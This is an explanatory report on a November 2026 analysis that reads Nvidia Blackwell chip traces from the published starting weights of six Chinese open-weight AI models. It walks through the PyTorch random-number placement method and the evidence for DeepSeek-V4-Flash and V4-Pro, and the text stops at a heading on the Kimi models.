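# The six Chinese AI models reported to carry traces of Nvidia Blackwell chips

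## What did the November 2026 report say about the six models?

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six recent AI models from four Chinese companies carry numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot be exported to China without a US licence. The companies are the AI start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and Ant Group, the firm behind the payment service Alipay. For his report, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, DePue analysed the models themselves, which the companies had put online for anyone to download. He used no leaked documents or insider accounts.

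DePue leads Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, according to the TechCrunch story that Owen (2026) draws on in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. He dropped out of college, joined OpenAI through its residency programme and worked on Sora, its video generator, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora*. His credentials matter less than they would if he were relaying claims from a secret source, because anyone with the same files and enough computing time can repeat his search and check the result.

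DePue's method assigns each of the six models a chip type. These types fall into two groups, both within the Blackwell generation.

| Model | Maker | Released | Chip type read from the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
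| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The six models may represent only five separate cases. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same pseudorandom numbers as Kimi K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with further training. DeepSeek's two models came out in the same month but have different readings, so if both readings are right, the company had access to both kinds of Blackwell system.

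Older models from the same four companies showed traces of Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. Leaving aside one mixed case from Moonshot, the last models to show Hopper traces before each company's change were DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) and Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026). These are release dates. Each company must have switched some time before its first Blackwell model appeared, because a developer creates a model's starting values before training, and training a model this size takes weeks or months. Some press accounts misread the dates. Barmann (2026), in *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, took them to mean that the companies began training on Nvidia's restricted chips only between April and October 2026.

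DePue's method identified Hopper chips, not Blackwell, in the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are clusters of chips designed solely for AI, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia trace in the weights Meituan released. The method therefore does not return "Blackwell" for every recent Chinese model, which would have been a reason to doubt it.

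### Weights, training and starting weights

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns its input into that output. Two models with the same design behave quite differently if their weights differ.

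During training, the developer's chips run the model on an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process many times. For most of the six models, DePue assumes a training run of two to three months on hundreds or thousands of chips.

Every weight needs a value before the first adjustment. In a step called initialization, developers generally set most of these starting weights to small pseudorandom numbers, because units that began with identical weights would all receive identical corrections and would never come to do different jobs. Pseudorandom numbers look random but are determined entirely by a single number, the seed, which a developer feeds into a generator. Owen explains that this is deliberate, so that engineers can use the same seed and settings to get the same numbers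 again and rerun an experiment from the same point.

The chip splits the job of filling in the starting weights among many parallel workers. Different types of chip use different numbers of workers, which changes where in the model each pseudorandom number lands. Training then overwrites most of the result. DePue recovered what was left and searched for the seed and chip type that would reproduce it.

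The finding is about which chip created the models' starting weights. Creating those weights is a tiny part of the work of making a model, and a developer can do it on different chips from the ones used for training. DePue wrote in the report that the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". He was less careful elsewhere. His list of main findings uses the phrase "read as Blackwell-trained" for the six models, and in his post on X, which PC Format embedded in *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), he announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. Much of the press followed the bolder wording. The inference is unproven but reasonable, since a company with a cluster ready for a big training run has little reason to create the starting weights somewhere else.

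The search was possible only because all six models are open-weight, so anyone can download and inspect their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the output, so an outsider cannot run the same search on those models.

### Hopper, Blackwell and the two kinds of Blackwell system

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first made to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. Drawing a scene and training a model both require many small calculations that can run at the same time, so GPUs have become the standard equipment for AI.

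Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every couple of years. The recent ones are Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, in that order, with Rubin to follow. According to the launch specifications in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, a Hopper chip has 80 billion transistors and performs up to 990 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format in AI work. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, spread over two joined pieces of silicon, and performs up to 2,250 trillion. On paper, a company needs fewer than half as many Blackwell chips as Hopper chips for the same run.

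Each of these chips contains many copies of a processing unit that Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor (SM), and DePue's readings depend on how many there are. The relevant Hopper chips (the H100 SXM, H200 and H800) have 132. The B200 and B300 show up as having 148 SMs, and the GB200 and GB300 as having 152.

The method cannot distinguish between chips with the same number of SMs, such as the B200 and B300, the GB200 and GB300, or the H800, H100 and H200. Unemployment Labs therefore relied on the companies' own disclosures when it listed DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier Kimi models beside the H800.

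The letter G stands for Grace, Nvidia's line of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a computer and send work to its GPUs. A plain B200 or B300 goes in a fairly ordinary server. The vendor Exxact describes Nvidia's DGX B200 as combining eight Blackwell GPUs with an x86 processor, the type used in most of the world's servers. Nvidia also supplies the eight GPUs on a separate board, the HGX B200, which other companies build into machines of their own design. The DGX B300 is similar to the DGX B200. Another vendor, OpenZeka, lists it with eight B300 GPUs and two Intel Xeon processors in a box about 45 centimetres high, which draws around 14.5 kilowatts and can use air or liquid cooling.

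GB200 and GB300 systems link 72 GPUs in a single rack. Nvidia joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace CPU to make a GB200 "superchip", and 36 of these fill a liquid-cooled rack called the GB200 NVL72. Fast links let the 72 GPUs work as one very large GPU. The GB300 NVL72 has the same number of GPUs and CPUs but uses Blackwell Ultra, the improved version that is also in the B300. Fast links matter for big models because no single chip can hold all the weights, so the chips must constantly pass partial results to each other. With eight-GPU servers, that traffic has to travel between servers once a model needs more than eight GPUs.

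DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two Kimi models and Ling-3.1-flash probably each began on a rack of 72 GPUs, but the reading does not establish this. Nvidia also sells a smaller variant, the GB200 NVL4, with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs on one board. In his technical notes on the B200, Lockwood says he thinks the NVL4 suits traditional scientific computing more than the work for which companies buy the full rack. That makes it an unlikely, though not impossible, system for a large language model.

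### Why the chip type matters, and what was new

Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, and DePue knew of no report that Washington had granted one. The rules for Hopper chips have been looser at least since 2026, when the US government began to allow H200 sales in return for a 25% share, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Traces of Blackwell chips in a model therefore raise a question about access that traces of Hopper chips in a new model may not.

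Suspicion of DeepSeek and Moonshot was already public. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, published in December 2025, relied on unnamed sources. In the summer of 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, citing US intelligence. Neither the journalists nor the officials had published technical evidence that an outsider could check.

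Developers' disclosures usually don't let outsiders determine which chips trained a model. In *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, reported that it could find no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analysed. DePue developed a way to get at least part of the answer from the weights, even if the developer doesn't want to disclose it. He tested it on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and his readings matched the developers' statements for all 24.

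The report came out the week Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, amid a scandal over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a company the US suspects of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Barmann suggested that Megaspeed might have supplied the Blackwell chips, but acknowledged there was no proof. DePue's evidence doesn't support that suggestion, because the position of numbers in a file doesn't show who supplied the chip. The traces do point to more companies than the earlier allegations DePue cites in his summary, which concern DeepSeek and Moonshot but not MiniMax or Ant Group.

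## How can published weights show which chip created them?

DePue inferred each model's chip type from one number, the thread count, which is how many parallel workers (threads) filled in the starting weights. PyTorch, the free software library most AI developers use to build and train large models, sets the thread count based on the number of SMs on the chip. The thread count determines where each pseudorandom value lands, so anyone who can recover enough of the starting weights from a published file can use the positions of the values to work out the thread count, and then the chip type.

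### One stream of numbers for each thread

On a GPU, PyTorch gets its pseudorandom numbers from a generator named Philox. Many older generators compute each number from the one before, so a program must compute the first 999,999 numbers to reach the millionth. Philox instead takes a seed and a counter, scrambles them in ten rounds of multiplication and mixing, and outputs four numbers. A program can skip ahead by using a higher counter.

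This suits a GPU, because hundreds of thousands of threads can start at different places without waiting for one another. It also helps anyone reconstructing a model's starting weights, since they can compute the value at one position without generating the millions before it.

PyTorch runs Philox through cuRAND, Nvidia's library for random numbers. The library's reference, *Device API*, lists three inputs for setting up a Philox stream: a seed, a subsequence and an offset. PyTorch gives every thread the same seed and uses the thread's number, counted from 0, as the subsequence. The offset sets how far along its stream each thread begins. Each thread therefore has its own fixed stream of numbers.

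The chip type does not affect these streams. With the same seed and offset, thread 1,896 draws the same numbers on a Hopper chip as on a Blackwell chip. PyTorch then converts the raw draws into weights. Developers commonly ask for a bell curve centred on zero, so PyTorch reshapes the draws to fit the curve and multiplies them by the developer's chosen spread. The conversion does not change any value's position.

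### How PyTorch places the numbers

A model's weights come in blocks, most of them large tables, and PyTorch fills one block at a time. It treats each block as a single line of positions, numbered from 0. Thread 0 puts its first number in position 0, thread 1 puts its first number in position 1, and so on until every thread has placed one number. Thread 0 then puts its second number in the next free position, and the other threads follow in the same order.

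With T threads, the value in position i comes from thread i mod T, the remainder when i is divided by T. It is that thread's draw number floor(i/T), which is i/T rounded down, counting the thread's first number for the block as draw 0.

Anyone can check this rule in PyTorch's public source code. The placement code is in Gemfury's *DistributionTemplates.h*, a copy of a file from PyTorch 1.8.0, released in 2021, years before any of the six models. In that code, each thread draws four numbers at once because Philox produces them in fours. Thread t puts them in positions t, t + T, t + 2T and t + 3T, then jumps ahead and draws four more. The rule holds because the values end up exactly where they would if each thread drew one number per pass.

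PyTorch splits a block that is too large for 32-bit addressing into pieces and fills each piece as a separate job, so anyone applying the rule to a very large table has to restart the position count at 0 in each piece.

### From SMs to the thread count

PyTorch organises threads in groups of 256. Each SM on the Hopper and Blackwell chips in question can hold 2,048 threads, or eight groups. PyTorch multiplies the chip's number of SMs by eight and uses that many groups for any block large enough to need them. The thread count is therefore 2,048 times the number of SMs. The same arithmetic appears in Debian's *rng_prims.py*, a file from PyTorch 2.6.0, which came out in 2025. According to a comment in the file, the calculation was copied from the placement code, so the formula stayed the same between those two versions.

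The table applies the formula to the three chip types and then works out which thread fills position 305,000.

| Chip type | SMs | Thread count | Thread that fills position 305,000 | Draw number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 34,664 | 1 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 1,896 | 1 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 305,000 | 0 |

With the same seed, a Hopper chip, a B200 and a GB200 put unrelated values at position 305,000. On the Hopper chip, the first pass ends at position 270,335, so position 305,000 falls in the second pass, where thread 34,664 fills it with that thread's second number. The B200's first pass is longer but still ends before position 305,000, which thread 1,896 fills with its second number. On the GB200, the position falls within the first pass, so thread 305,000 fills it with its first number.

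The thread count is the number of SMs multiplied by the threads each can hold, so it doesn't identify a specific product. Any chip that presents 148 SMs with room for 2,048 threads each will produce the B200 layout, which is why DePue had to consider a specially configured AMD chip. The thread counts do rule out Nvidia's recent gaming and workstation chips, which hold 1,536 threads per SM, because neither Blackwell count (303,104 or 311,296) is a multiple of 1,536.

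### How far the layouts differ

Part of a language model might be a table with 120,000 rows of 4,096 weights each. All three thread counts are multiples of 4,096, so each pass of the threads fills exactly 66 rows on a Hopper chip, 74 on a B200 and 76 on a GB200.

On a Hopper chip, row 100,000 is row 10 of pass 1,515, counting rows and passes from 0. With the same seed, a B200 would put the same 4,096 numbers in row 112,120, and a GB200 would put them in row 115,150. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* notes that the correct seed with the wrong thread count gives the right numbers in the wrong positions.

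The layouts agree only during the first pass, when each thread places its first number. Here the first 66 rows, about 0.06% of the table, would be identical on all three chips, and every later row would differ between Hopper and Blackwell. Owen repeats a simplified example from DePue's report in which 48 writers fill a line of boxes, then 40 writers fill it again, and 6% of the values stay in the same boxes. The share is that high only because the line is short; the first 40 boxes agree however many follow.

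A nearly correct thread count is therefore no better than a badly wrong one. The B200 and GB200 differ by only four SMs, less than 3%, but after the first pass their layouts have no position in common. If a model that began on a GB200 is tested against the B200 layout, nearly all of the match disappears, so the test can distinguish the two Blackwell systems.

Small blocks can't show which chip created them. For a block of 200,000 weights, PyTorch starts only as many threads as it needs, rounded up to a full group of 256. Each thread places one number, and thread i fills position i on every chip. A block must have more than 270,336 weights to separate Hopper from Blackwell, and more than 303,104 to separate the two Blackwell types. The surviving weights must also lie beyond those points. A match in the first 270,336 positions can confirm the seed, but it fits all three chip types equally well.

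A small block might still carry an indirect trace if PyTorch filled it after a larger one. When PyTorch finishes a block, it moves the offset forward so that the threads do not reuse old numbers, by an amount that depends on the thread count. After a block of 1.2 million weights, for example, the offset moves forward by eight draws on a Hopper chip but by four on either Blackwell type. A small block filled next would therefore start at a different point in each stream on Hopper than on Blackwell. To use this trace, an outsider would need to know the size and order of everything the developer initialized beforehand.

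### What survives training

This depends on training leaving some trace of the starting weights. Some of those weights stay almost unchanged because the model never uses them.

A language model begins by looking up each symbol of its input in a large table. A symbol is a word, a fragment of a word or a special marker, and the table has one row of weights for each. Developers usually include spare rows, either to leave room for markers they may want later or to bring the table up to a size that suits the hardware. Training corrects a row only when its symbol appears in the text, so a row whose symbol never appears can keep its starting weights through months of training.

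Many developers also shrink all the weights very slightly at each step, which discourages the model from relying on a few large weights. Depending on the developer's settings, this technique, called weight decay, may also shrink a spare row, but it multiplies every weight in the row by the same factor, so the pattern remains. Correlation is therefore a good way to compare a surviving row with a reconstructed one, because it measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, whatever their scale. A correlation of 1 means that they do so perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.

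Spare rows survive better in some parts of a model than in others. A second table, at the output end, helps turn the model's result into a probability for each possible next symbol. Training lowers the probability of every symbol that did not come next, including symbols that never occur, so it changes the spare rows in this table. Some developers save space by using one table for both input and output, which exposes all its rows to these changes.

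Rows that survive can sometimes be reproduced exactly. According to Antipov (2026, *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*), DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced bit for bit most of the rows he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which he could not do on an H100.

Most weights change during training, but they may still slightly resemble their starting values. A trained weight is its starting value, perhaps shrunk, plus the sum of all the corrections. If the corrections are large, the starting value is only a small part of the result, and a single weight provides no evidence. DePue's report, as quoted by Owen, describes the remaining resemblance as a "weak but measurable relationship".

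A weak correlation is easier to detect with more weights. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers typically have a chance correlation of about 1 divided by the square root of n. With 10,000 weights that is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 would be five times the typical chance result, or 5 sigma. With a million weights, chance produces about 0.001, so the same correlation would be 50 sigma. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, so someone who knows exactly which pattern to compare them with can distinguish even a very faint trace from chance.

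Separate research makes it more believable that traces of the initialization seed survive training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained models already have reproducible biases towards some predictions, and used these biases as a persistent identifier of the seed. The aim was to establish a model's origin, such as whether it descends from another model. The study used the models' predictions and did not try to identify chips. Inferring a chip type from a trace of the seed still depends on PyTorch's placement rule.

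### The search for the seed and the layout

DePue had to find the thread count and the seed together, because an error in either one prevents a match. He didn't know the seed, and he couldn't read the thread count off a surviving row because its thousands of small numbers have no labels showing which thread drew them.

For each candidate seed and thread count, the search program computes the values that PyTorch would have placed in certain positions and scores how well they match the published weights there. Almost every combination scores close to zero, so the correct one stands out if it is among the candidates. Emergent reports that DePue's comparison covers thousands of values, including both weights that training changed and weights that it didn't.

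Across all the models, Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, enough to pair each of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds with about 1,400 layouts. Nvidia's library accepts 64-bit seeds, of which there are about 18 quintillion, or roughly 3 million times the number of combinations tried. The search can still succeed because people tend to choose short, memorable seeds, such as 42 or 1234, and usually have no reason to keep them secret.

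There may be cleverer ways to find a seed than guessing. Philox's designers built it for speed and good statistical behaviour, not for encryption. Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, analysed Philox and a related generator, Threefry, and reported practical attacks that need little computation on the generators most widely used in AI. DePue's search would work even against a generator with no known flaw, provided the seed was among the guesses.

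A searcher has to guess more than two numbers. A large model may not fit on one chip even at this early stage, so developers often divide a block among several chips, and each chip fills its own slice. The placement rule then applies within each slice, so the searcher needs to know how the developer divided the block. The searcher also needs to know how the developer turned raw draws into weights, since a bell curve and an even spread give different values from the same draws. A mistake on any of these points is likely to make the search fail, and much less likely to produce a strong match for the wrong chip, because the numbers would have to agree, position by position, with a layout the developer never used.

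With trillions of attempts, some incorrect combination is bound to match fairly well by luck. To guard against this, DePue chose the best seed and thread count using one part of the model, then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search. A combination that matched the first set of weights only by luck should fail this second test. The correct combination should keep working, since the same seed and thread count produced both sets.

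This held-out test is a good safeguard against false matches from a large search, but it cannot show that PyTorch on a real chip behaves as the formula predicts. DePue therefore used physical Blackwell chips to confirm the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For the other four models, the link to Blackwell assumes that the calculated layout matches the one a real chip would produce. That assumption is modest, because the formula is in public code and both Blackwell thread counts have passed a test on real chips.

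Antipov notes that DePue put his checking code and samples of the weights on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that others could repeat part of the work. When Antipov wrote on 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings.

### When the method gives no reading

The method works only if the developer created the starting weights on a GPU, using PyTorch or other software that follows the same placement rule. Many models will not meet this condition.

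A developer can create the starting weights on a CPU and then copy them to the GPUs. PyTorch does not use Philox on a CPU. In an error message in Debian's copy of the code, PyTorch's developers wrote that they were still discussing a Philox generator for CPUs. The CPU generator does not divide its work according to a GPU's SM count, so the weights would carry no trace of the GPU, and even a perfect reconstruction of the seed would not reveal the chip type.

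Other software can place the numbers differently on the same GPU. A post in the Nvidia developer forum thread *CURAND* quotes a rule from an old guide to Nvidia's library for a generator named XORWOW. Like PyTorch's rule, it uses a remainder and a rounded-down quotient, but its thread count is always 4,096, so the layout does not change with the chip. Google's JAX, the main alternative to PyTorch for training large models, uses Threefry by default, and its developers designed it to give the same numbers on different kinds of hardware. A model initialized that way would contain no evidence of the chip's SM count.

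The search can also fail on a model that did start with PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU. The developer may have picked a long, random seed outside the range searched. Training may have changed the weights too much, with no spare rows to check instead. The developer may also have trimmed or overwritten the spare rows before release. A blank result is therefore weak evidence about hardware. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows no Nvidia trace, which fits the company's statement that it used other chips but would also fit a model that began on a CPU.

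Even a correct identification of the chip can be misleading about dates if a developer builds a new model from an old one. The new model keeps the old weights, including whatever remains of their starting values, so it will carry traces of the chip that created the original weights. Any parts the developer adds get their own starting weights, possibly from a different chip, as seems to have happened in one of Moonshot's models.

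Developers who don't want to reveal their hardware can now easily hide it by creating the starting weights on a CPU, which takes little computation compared with the training run, or by using a long random seed that a search of this kind would be very unlikely to find. DePue's method may therefore work less well on models that companies begin after November 2026, because they now know that weights can show which chip created them.

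## What was found in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro?

DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April 2026, seven months before DePue publicly showed that starting weights can identify a chip. According to his readings, Flash began on a B200 or B300 and Pro on a GB200 or GB300. The evidence for Flash is more direct, because he ran PyTorch on a physical B300 and got most of the numbers DeepSeek had published, whereas he reported no such test for Pro.

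### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4

Both V4 models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights are divided into groups called experts and the model uses only a few experts for each token it processes. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion active for each token, and Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens of text and Flash on 32 trillion. Training computation grows with both the number of active weights and the amount of text, so Pro needed almost four times as much as Flash.

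| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | December 2024 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| SMs, from the weights | 132 | 148 | 152 |
| Matching chips | H100 SXM, H200 or H800 | B200 or B300 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Training chip that DeepSeek named | H800 | None | None |
| Test on a physical Blackwell chip | None | Matched on a B300 | None |

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DePue's Hopper reading for V3 matches that disclosure. DeepSeek also built V4's training software on V3's, so a quirk in its code that made a Hopper chip look like a Blackwell chip would probably show up in V3 too, unless the engineers introduced the quirk later.

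The readings don't give a precise date for the switch. DeepSeek's main releases between V3 and V4 continued from V3's weights, so they would carry Hopper traces whatever chips DeepSeek was using by then. Press reports in late February 2026 described V4's release as imminent, and DePue assumes that the main training run took two to three months for Pro and six to eight weeks for Flash. DeepSeek therefore probably created Pro's starting weights around the end of 2025 or earlier.

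### How well the weights match

Both V4 models have a best score of at least 49 sigma, because that is the lowest best score Unemployment Labs reports for any of the six. The highest is 1,385. DePue expected the best accidental match in his search to reach only about 8 sigma.

The top figure, 1,385, is probably Flash's. Flash's input table has a row of 4,096 weights for each symbol, and DePue's test on a physical chip used 469 rows. If all those rows came from that table, they contain 1,921,024 weights. A perfect correlation over that many weights would score the square root of their number, which is 1,386. The near match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Flash's score comes from those rows and that training left them almost unchanged.

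Pro's score is at least 49 sigma, which could come from very different kinds of evidence. A perfect match over 2,401 weights would be enough, fewer than the 7,168 in a single row of Pro's input table. A correlation of 0.01 across 24 million trained weights would give the same score. Either would be far beyond chance, but a surviving row would be much easier to check than a faint resemblance spread over millions of weights.

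### The test on a physical B300

For Flash, DePue compared the output of standard PyTorch on a B300 with 469 selected rows from DeepSeek's file. According to Antipov, 461 of the rows had a correlation above 0.99 with the B300's output, and 445 were identical bit for bit. DePue could not reproduce the rows on an H100.

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and two rows match bit for bit only if all of those bits are the same. Correlation is a looser test because it ignores scale and tolerates small differences. Two rows with a correlation of 0.99 could still have random differences about 14% as large as the weights' typical size.

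An exact match confirms more of the reconstruction than a perfect correlation does. To get one, DePue needed the right seed, thread count, starting point in each thread's stream, conversion from raw draws to weights, spread and rounding. A wrong spread would leave the correlation at 1 but prevent nearly every exact match. If each row has 4,096 weights, the 445 identical rows contain about 1.8 million numbers, and even one row is far too long to match by chance.

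How DePue chose the 469 rows matters little. He could have raised the share that matched by picking promising ones, but he could not have made a B300 produce the exact numbers in DeepSeek's file. Another 16 rows scored above 0.99 without being identical, and slight changes during or after training would explain the differences. The remaining eight may have changed more.

The failure on the H100 shows that the match depends on the layout as well as the seed. DePue also checked the numerical values and ruled out a specially configured AMD chip as the source of Flash's layout.

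The exact match is hard to reconcile with the weight decay of 0.1 that DeepSeek lists for the whole model, including the input table. At the settings in its technical report, each training step would multiply an unused row by about 0.999973 for most of the run. Flash's training took more than 400,000 steps, which would have shrunk the row to less than a thousandth of its original size. The shrunken row could still correlate with the B300's output but could not match that output bit for bit.

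DeepSeek probably switched weight decay off for these rows, as some developers do for the whole input table. If so, the published settings are a simplification. The question matters for explaining why so much of Flash's starting state survived, but it gives little reason to doubt the match, because weight decay could destroy an exact match with a B300's output but could not create one.

For Pro, the evidence from physical chips is indirect. DePue ran PyTorch on a GB200 to check Kimi K3, which also reads as 152 SMs, and the chip reproduced K3's surviving rows. Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra reads as 152 SMs too, and Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of that model's training. These results make it likely that a 152-SM layout points to a GB200 or GB300. They don't confirm that DePue found the right seed and layout for Pro itself, for which he relied on the strength of the match and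 on weights he had kept out of the search. Anyone with a GB200 and Pro's seed could try to reproduce Pro's rows on the chip, as DePue did for K3.

### Two layouts in one release

If DeepSeek had both kinds of Blackwell system, it may have put the larger model on racks of 72 linked GPUs and the smaller one on ordinary eight-GPU servers. That would make sense, because a model with 1.6 trillion weights gains more from the racks' fast links.

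The readings don't establish that division of work, though. DeepSeek could have started the two models months apart, as it acquired or rented different machines, or moved either model to other chips after creating the starting weights. DeepSeek's technical report describes a scheduler that can interrupt any task on its GPU cluster for more urgent work, so even within that cluster a job may not have run on the same machines throughout.

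The two layouts imply only that there were enough chips of each kind to create the starting weights, not that there were two large clusters. DePue's estimates of 1,000 to 1,500 GPUs for Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for Pro depend on the further assumption that each model was trained on the type of chip that created its starting weights.

The two readings together are harder to explain as an accident. If an unusual software setting caused a different chip to use Flash's thread count of 303,104, another setting would be needed to produce Pro's 311,296. Both numbers would also have to match the thread counts of real Blackwell products by coincidence.

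### What DeepSeek disclosed about its hardware

DeepSeek did not name V4's training chips in the chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* on infrastructure and training settings, but those chapters contain some clues. The engineers used TorchFX, a PyTorch tool, in their training software, which fits the method's assumption that PyTorch created the starting weights. They also wrote of "GPU training schedules" but called Huawei's chips NPUs.

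DeepSeek's account of the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to correct each weight, contains a more specific clue. Many parts of a chip add to the same totals during this stage, and rounding can change those totals slightly if the order of addition varies between runs. DeepSeek wanted identical results on every run, so its engineers gave each SM its own place to store partial sums and then combined them in a fixed order. A model doesn't need a backward pass to answer users, so this code is for training, and the use of Nvidia's term SM suggests that DeepSeek wrote it with Nvidia hardware in mind.

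This evidence supports training on Nvidia chips independently of DePue's analysis, but it doesn't identify the generation, since Hopper and Blackwell chips both have SMs. DeepSeek's engineers also noted that existing hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers at the same peak speed as two 8-bit numbers. This fits Blackwell slightly better, because only Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers. But DeepSeek could have taken this from public specifications, and it designed V4 partly for other people's hardware, so the remark is weak evidence about its own cluster.

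### Could DeepSeek have trained V4 on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek prepared V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and may have trained it on them too, but a chip can be suitable for running V4 without having been used to train it. To run a model, a chip reads fixed weights and computes an output. Training also requires it to store intermediate results, perform the backward pass, keep extra numbers for each weight and stay synchronized with hundreds or thousands of other chips for weeks.

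DeepSeek's technical report covers one test on Huawei hardware. Because the experts in a large model sit on different chips, the chips spend a lot of time exchanging data. DeepSeek developed a way to calculate and exchange data at the same time, and tested it on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. It reported a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use, and up to 1.96 times for work where fast responses matter most. The code it released publicly was for Nvidia chips.

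DeepSeek listed reinforcement learning among the uses that gained most from the faster method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the developer scores them, and training then adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The chips that generate the answers are only running the model, even though this is part of training. DeepSeek could have used Ascend chips to generate answers for V4, although its speed test doesn't establish that it did. Either way, this wouldn't affect DePue's reading, because reinforcement learning comes long after the starting weights are created.

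DeepSeek also gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks before V4's release to tune their processors for the model, according to a Reuters report cited in Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026). Nvidia and AMD did not get the same access. This sounds like preparation for running a nearly finished model. If DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers would probably have been working with the model's design for months already.

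Nvidia advertised that a GB200 NVL72 rack could run V4-Pro at more than 150 tokens per second for each user, and it also published results from B300 servers. Those systems match the two kinds in DePue's readings, but Nvidia was describing what its customers could use to run V4, so the results are not evidence of how DeepSeek made it.

DeepSeek had a practical reason to prefer Blackwell for training. *DeepSeek CEO Believes NVIDIA Is Now "Digging Its Own Grave"* (Saleem, 2026) covers remarks by the company's chief executive about China's shortage of computing power and Huawei's efforts to catch up. The headline equates one GB300 with four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. At that ratio, a training run on 2,000 GB300s would need about 8,000 Ascend 950s, and connecting more chips adds difficulties. The article dates from July 2026, after V4's release, and its comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek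 had used a GB300.

DePue's match doesn't rule out that DeepSeek started on Blackwell chips and then trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. But DeepSeek would have had little reason to switch, and its description of the backward pass suggests that it used Nvidia chips. It seems even less likely that DeepSeek used Huawei chips from the start, because Huawei's software would have had to place Flash's numbers exactly as PyTorch does on a chip with 148 SMs.

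### The earlier allegations about DeepSeek

In December 2025, The Information published a story about banned chips at DeepSeek. Nvidia responded that it had seen nothing to substantiate the smuggling the story described, and that it would pursue any tips it received.

Two months later, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Intelligibberish added that the Trump administration said the training took place at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. If that is right, DeepSeek used chips inside China rather than simply renting them in another country.

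The official spoke before DeepSeek released V4, when outsiders had no weights to examine. DePue's analysis therefore tests an earlier claim, and the part about Blackwell holds up well. The B300 test gives strong support for Flash and good but less direct support for Pro. But the traces can't confirm that the training itself ran on Blackwell chips or that it took place in Inner Mongolia.

The journalists' sources and the US official may have relied on some of the same information, so their accounts can't be counted as two separate confirmations. DePue's evidence is separate because, although the allegations may have encouraged him to look at DeepSeek, they could not have affected whether a B300 reproduced 445 rows of its model.

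## What was found in Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro?

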